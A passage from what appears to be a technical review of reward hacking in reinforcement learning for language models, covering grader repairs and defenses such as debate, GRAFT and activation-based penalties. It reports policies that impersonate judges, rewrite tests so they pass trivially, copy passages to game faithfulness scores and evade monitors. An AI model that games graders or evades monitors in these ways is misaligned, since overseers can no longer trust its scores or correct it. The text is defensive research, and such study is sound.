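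The theorem proves that an audit can miss the difference, not that it usually will, so audits can still be useful. The proof relies on changing the starting policy while the audit answers stay fixed. A developer who instead audits the starting policy's own answers can measure the covariances in the table and get an early forecast, though the forecast may become outdated as training changes the policy.

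Audits that only rank answers also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves all rankings the same but has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β. Repairs often change this scale, so a repaired grader can move the policy more or less than before even if its ranking accuracy stays the same. GRPO avoids this problem when it divides rewards by their standard deviation.

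### Measuring the optimized policies

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a developer can identify the outcome of a repair by optimizing one policy against the original grader and another against the repaired one. The developer then compares the two policies' true quality and their average level of every other known bias. If quality rises and none of those other biases changes, the repair succeeded.

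The proof is short because these measurements are also how they define the outcomes. Its assumptions are more demanding:

- Scores and features must stay within finite limits on the answers the starting policy can write.
- No listed feature may be an exact combination of the others.
- Each feature must be able to vary while the rest stay fixed. Length and the number of exclamation marks break this rule, since a three-word answer has no room for twenty exclamation marks.
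- The developer must have a complete list of the features that don't affect quality, and must be able to measure quality itself.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet, particularly for essays and advice. A reference grader can stand in for true quality, but it may share weaknesses with the training grader. Comparing averages can also miss changes that cancel out, such as when a policy becomes overconfident on hard questions and too cautious on easy ones.

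Lamparth and colleagues recommend a short GRPO run, or best-of-*N* selection, with at least two starting policies from different model families. They also recommend tracking length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness, regardless of which one the repair targets.

### Published repairs tested again

Lamparth and colleagues retested two published corrections for length bias on five reward models, using best-of-*N* selection. One is the projection repair by Fein and colleagues. The other, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it from the score.

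On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, the calibration reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 by the usual measure, which pools answers to all prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, the comparison that matters for training, the four strongest reward models all favoured shorter answers after calibration. In three of them, the correlation was further from zero than before. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer answers after calibration, and the same four did so more strongly than before.

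The effect on quality was mixed. Length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval fell in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points in one case. Two of the declines were larger than the margin Lamparth and colleagues allowed for noise. They couldn't tell whether these two declines came from substitution or overcorrection, because they didn't track the other biases in this test. The projection repair did better, improving results for four of the five reward models.

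They then surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in reward models or preference training, and found none with enough evidence to establish a successful removal:

| Evidence | Works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting, including two works where only the retest showed it | 5 |
| Quality rose in the optimized policy, but the work didn't track a stated list of other biases | 12 |
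| No measurement of the change in quality in an optimized policy | 13 |

None of the studies measured confidence in an optimized policy, although the GRPO experiment suggests that length corrections can affect it. The policy test in *BiasReducer* has a similar gap. Most of these repairs may still work well, since the missing measurements aren't evidence that they fail.

### Copying in retrieval-based answers

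A penalty can also redirect a policy when the reward is a simple formula rather than a learned model. Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant passages and a language model answers from them. Judges often grade such answers without an answer key, for instance by checking whether the passages support each claim. Nagori trained policies with GRPO and a related algorithm, GDPO, using word-matching measures that take little compute in place of the judges' criteria. Copying a passage word for word scores well on overlap with the source, even if the copied text doesn't answer the question.

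To find out how attempts to prevent gaming affect copying, Nagori compared four setups, with and without a format penalty and with and without a cleaning step, over six matched random seeds. The copy rate was 0.99 with the format penalty and 0.27 with cleaning alone, so the penalty had increased copying. This may be because the penalty levels off at a maximum. Once all the answers in a group receive the same penalty, it cancels out of their advantages, and differences in overlap have more influence on what the policy learns.

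Copying often interfered with answering the question. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, the original models were right 51% of the time. Policies trained with the pipeline's own trainer averaged 21%, counting only answers that a policy stated itself. This comparison reflects all of training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the format penalty. Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.74). Both results are weaker evidence than the controlled comparison of copy rates.

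A judge without an answer key would rate the copied text as highly faithful to its source. One common measure, RAGAS Faithfulness, returned no score for 28% to 41% of answers from the policies that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% for the original models. Its average therefore left out many of the answers that most needed checking. Copying appeared in three model families. It also appeared on papers published after the models' training data ended, so the models weren't just reciting memorized text.

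*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in longer answers. Its experiments used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-9B on a reward for sentences supported by the retrieved passages. A KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but answers became shorter and emptier, and refusals rose. A direct penalty on copying reduced it, but the policy then declined to answer 64.5% of questions. Empty sentences, like copied ones, contain little that a checker could mark as unsupported.

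### When a repair doesn't cause substitution

Substitution occurred in these cases, but it isn't inevitable. Under the formula for a repair's side effects, a feature changes only if it varies with the targeted one. Even a clear correlation in one set of answers doesn't guarantee substitution elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and prompt. In their GRPO runs, penalizing length did not significantly change sycophancy, although this correlation suggested it might increase. The runs used a different model and different prompts, which may explain the result.

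Some side effects are also harmless. Nagori found that policies which repeated the question inside a marked section remained as accurate as before. When a policy stated its answer before copying a passage, the copied text added clutter but left the answer intact. A new habit matters only if it affects quality, so counting new habits isn't enough to judge a repair.

Tracking several features in the optimized policy's answers can reveal many harmful substitutions, but only among those features. Lamparth and colleagues therefore limit the conclusion to "no substitution within the measured panel". Repairing several biases together still requires this check, because the combined repair can also pass an audit but fail on the policy's answers.

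### Updating a bias map during training

A bias map that guides repairs needs to record how features vary together in the policy's answers, as well as how each affects the score. If length and confidence have a strong negative covariance, a developer can expect fixing the length bias to raise confidence, and can prepare a test for that increase before training.

The map also needs regular updates. After a short period of training, the developer would sample new answers, remeasure the features and their covariances, and recalculate each feature's effect on the score. If the grader's weights stay fixed, the old bias directions are a reasonable starting point, but new kinds of answers may activate other parts of the network. Matched edits to the new answers would show whether the directions still capture the biases.

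No experiment has established how often to rebuild the map. In the runs by Lyu and colleagues, a replacement for a blocked exploit took hold with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps, so a developer who remaps every few hundred steps could miss the switch until the new exploit is common. It would take less work to track the known features at every evaluation and rebuild the map when one of them moves unexpectedly, or when the grader's score rises without a matching rise from the reference grader. Someone would still need to read some of the new answers, because a policy may have moved to a feature that isn't on the map.

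## Changes to training that limit exploitation

A repaired grader protects only against the biases its developer has found. Adding more judges doesn't remove this limit. Yue and Vance found that a panel keeps any doubt its members share. Policies trained with reasoning judges have learned tricks that fool stronger judges too. Other remedies change how training uses the grader. They don't require a complete list of its biases, but each has other requirements.

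### Debate with a critic

In debate training, a critic argues against each answer before the judge scores it. The judge may then catch errors it would otherwise miss. The policy also plays the critic, so the critic can improve as the policy does while the judge stays the same.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested this on competition mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The policy was similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which had no answer key. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge, so a weaker model was grading a stronger one.

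In each debate, the policy first writes a solution. It is then prompted as the critic and writes a short critique of that solution. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the solution, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. Training reinforces both roles, but the deployed model only writes solutions.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a post that, without a critic, the policy learned to hack the judge in every setup they tried. These setups included a weakened judge and a prompt that told the policy to give wrong answers. A common exploit was to insert comments that impersonated the judge, such as "The judge is convinced". With the ordinary judge, 30% of the way through training, about 90% of answers contained impersonation, and by 60% almost all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500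 and became more superficial.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Stays near the peak |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Levels off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between the judge and the answer key. The two-point gain is small, but the stability is more useful because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked. Some of that stability may come from slower learning, since Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A single policy trained equally slowly would be a fairer comparison.

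Debate could also partly compensate for a weaker judge. When the researchers turned off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, adding a rebuttal from the solver brought accuracy almost up to the level of debate with the ordinary judge. The rebuttal had made no difference with the ordinary judge. The judge may still need some minimum capability, though. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) found that debate improved results on code and logic tasks when the judge was above a certain level of capability.

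The main weakness of debate is that the critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote long critiques and won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but the critic still used bold text and exaggerated claims, and against the weakened judge it invented quotations. The developer discards the critic after training, so its habits matter less than the solver's. But a misleading critique can still deprive a good solution of its reward, and the word limit may leave no room to explain a subtle error. The limit also corrects for the judge's known bias toward length, so developers who use debate still need to know the judge's weaknesses.

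The critic also has to learn during training. Preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than training with the judge alone, and sometimes worse. Showing the judge two solutions at once made hacking start sooner.

The experiments tested debate only on mathematics, where a critic can point to a specific false step. A critic might also have challenged the invented rules in the refusals that fooled gpt-oss-120b, but the experiments did not test debate on essays or advice.

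### Confining exploits to removable parameters

Developers can also use a monitor, a program or model that flags suspected exploits, and lower the reward for flagged answers. But Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that policies can learn to evade even highly accurate monitors by exploiting the monitors' systematic errors.

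GRAFT, a method from researchers at the training programme MATS, Anthropic and other institutions, uses a monitor without changing the reward. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, add two small sets of new neurons to every layer of the policy and freeze the original weights. Both sets are active while the policy writes answers for the task. The monitor's verdict determines which set learns from each answer:

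| Answer | Reward | Update to the neurons kept | Update to the removable neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | Unchanged | Normal | Normal |
| Flagged | Unchanged | None | Doubled |

After training, the developer deletes the removable neurons, along with whatever they have learned about exploiting the grader. Before the deletion, the developer also trains the policy with only the kept neurons active, usually on separate tasks that contain no exploit, so that it still works without the others.

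One of the test tasks shows how GRAFT differs from a penalty. The policy answers questions such as what colour a banana is and earns 1 point for a correct answer. Adding "actually" or "indeed" earns another 0.1, but the monitor detects only "actually". If the developer subtracts 0.5 from flagged answers, "A banana is actually yellow" earns 0.6 and "A banana is indeed yellow" still earns 1.1. The penalty therefore teaches the policy to switch to the word that the monitor misses. GRAFT leaves both rewards at 1.1, so the policy gains nothing by evading the monitor.

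The largest reinforcement learning test used Qwen3-8B on Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzle from Khalifa and colleagues. At the start, 4.7% of the policy's answers contained exploits. The monitor detected only tests rewritten to pass trivially, and missed two other kinds of exploit. With a penalty, the policy stopped rewriting tests this way but removed one of the puzzle's rules in about 26% of answers, so a developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no exploitation. With GRAFT, up to 38% of answers contained trivial tests during training, but deleting the neurons reduced exploits of every kind to nearly zero. On a version of the puzzle that made cheating impossible, the policy also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than it had at the start. When both sets of neurons learned from every answer, deleting one set left exploits in about 22% of answers, so the monitor's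 verdicts were necessary.

It is less clear why GRAFT also removes exploits that the monitor misses, since these still update the neurons that the developer keeps. In Countdown-Code, other exploits never spread, probably because the policy was already earning full reward from trivial tests and they offered no additional advantage. This explanation might not hold if an undetected exploit earned more reward than the detected one. It also can't explain some of the smaller experiments, where the policy kept producing undetected exploits throughout training. In those experiments, the removable neurons may have learned something common to detected and undetected exploits, but Ward and colleagues have little direct evidence for this.

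Those smaller experiments used a model with 135 million parameters on six simple tasks. GRAFT reduced exploitation more than any other method tested, though policies trained with it often learned the intended task less well than those trained with a penalty. Deleting the neurons can also remove useful skills. If the policy produces only exploits during training, it has no good answers to learn from.

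The researchers also tried a version without reinforcement learning, fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on records of coding agents. Half of the records contained exploits, and the training labels identified one in five of those. When a prompt told the models to cheat, the GRAFT model cheated on none of 99 tasks, while the untrained model cheated on roughly 30%. Without that prompt, most methods had exploit rates below about 5%, so the benefit in ordinary use is unclear. Each method had only one training run.

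All the reinforcement learning monitors followed simple rules with deliberate blind spots, and Ward and colleagues chose tasks on which penalties fail. A model used as a monitor could make less predictable mistakes. Biases such as length are also difficult to monitor, because a monitor has to flag whole answers and there is no clear point at which a long answer becomes an exploit.

### Signs of shortcut-taking in the policy's activations

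A bias map describes the grader's activations, but the policy's activations can also show signs of exploitation. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained small models on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests. The models tried this from the start, but their new tests included checks that their own code failed. They went back to solving the problems honestly for about 15 steps, earned little reward, and then returned to rewriting tests, this time with tests that only printed messages. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, the models returned to rewriting tests sooner.

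The direction for shortcut-taking is the average difference in activations across 60 pairs of sentences written about situations other than programming. In one pair, the first sentence describes closing support tickets without fixing anything because the metric counts closures, and the second describes fixing the problem. An answer's position along this direction separated exploits from other answers with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for directions such as verbosity and formality.

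Their method, Advantage Modification, lowers the reward of answers with above-average shortcut scores before GRPO computes the advantages. In the more effective version,

adjusted reward = reward × (1 − α × σ(*z*)),

where *z* is how many standard deviations the answer's shortcut score lies above its group's mean, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)). Answers at or below the mean keep their full reward. Wu and Tang write that they measure the score at the prompt's last token, but that would give every answer in a group the same score, so they presumably mean the answer's last token.

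Raising the strength α from 1 to 2 cut one policy's exploit rate from 84.0% to 24.9%, probably because the exploit no longer earned more than code that compiles but fails the tests. Such code earns 0.5 points. A successful exploit earns 3.5 points, but if its *z* is 1, the adjusted reward is 0.94 when α is 1 and −1.6 when α is 2.

| Method | Phi-4-mini: exploits | Phi-4-mini: problems solved | Llama-3.2-3B: exploits | Llama-3.2-3B: problems solved |
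|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Removing the direction while the policy writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Advantage Modification | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

The researchers measured problem-solving without access to the tests, so cheating couldn't raise the scores. Advantage Modification had the best results, but the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, came fairly close with only a general instruction to look for exploits.

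Advantage Modification is still a penalty, so a policy might learn exploits that don't activate the shortcut direction. Wu and Tang found that ordinary training and training with exploits barely changed the direction, but they didn't report whether training with the penalty changes it. The method may also work less well against a judge's biases than against test rewriting, which closely resembles the shortcuts in the sentence pairs. A policy can learn to pad its answers without representing padding as a shortcut.

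### Detecting exploitation from training records

Developers can also search for exploitation without changing the reward or the updates. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces an agent that reads the training logs from CHERRL, the environment with planted biases. The agent can see the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus for the planted bias. It compares early and late answers, proposes a pattern that might be earning undeserved reward, measures how often the pattern appears and narrows down when it began to spread.

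The table compares its estimates of onset with the reference dates for the six runs in which the policy exploited a bias.

| Detector | Average error, in steps | Missed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Log-reading agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 20 | 0 |
| Log-reading agent with Qwen3.5-397B | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent, with its best model | 33 | 0 |
| Monitor that checks each step separately | 72, in the runs it detected | 3 |

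Most of the best agent's error came from the slow-spreading format bias, for which its estimate was 82 steps late but still within the reference range. In the other five runs, its estimates were off by about eight steps on average.

These figures show how well the agent can date exploitation in a recorded run. During a live run, it would have fewer later answers for comparison and might flag exploitation later. Every run in the table contained exploitation, so the results don't measure false alarms. The agent doesn't correct the exploitation it finds.

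Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, tested automatic detectors on games, simulated robots and navigation tasks. In 2,156 expert-labelled episodes, 78.4% of those the detectors flagged were real exploits (precision), and the detectors found 81.7% of all exploits (recall). A later version of the work reports the same figures for a method called Evaluator Stress Tests, so it is unclear how far they reflect the newer method.

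The 2025 version combines six detectors, some of which compare the reward with the true objective. This comparison is possible in a game with a known goal, but not for essays and advice. Shihab and colleagues also tuned the thresholds on the labelled episodes, using cross-validation, so the detectors could perform worse on new kinds of task.

### What developers need to know beforehand

Unlike repairing a grader, these methods can work without a description of each bias, but they depend on other knowledge:

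| Method | What the developer needs | What can remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing the grader | A description or examples of each bias | Biases that the policy won't exploit |
| Debate | A judge that can follow the critique, and limits on the critic | The errors a solution might contain |
| GRAFT | A monitor that detects some of the exploits | Related exploits that the monitor misses |
| Advantage Modification | Examples of shortcut-taking in general | The particular shortcut |
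| Log-reading agent | Answers and scores from throughout training | The bias and when exploitation began |

The alternatives to repair are most useful when the developer expects exploits but can't list them all. The developer can also combine them. For example, the log-reading agent might identify a new exploit, and the developer could then build a monitor for GRAFT to detect it and restart training from before the exploit began. If there are several monitors, Ward and colleagues suggest using some for penalties and others to decide which neurons learn. A developer could use the monitors that are hardest to evade for penalties.
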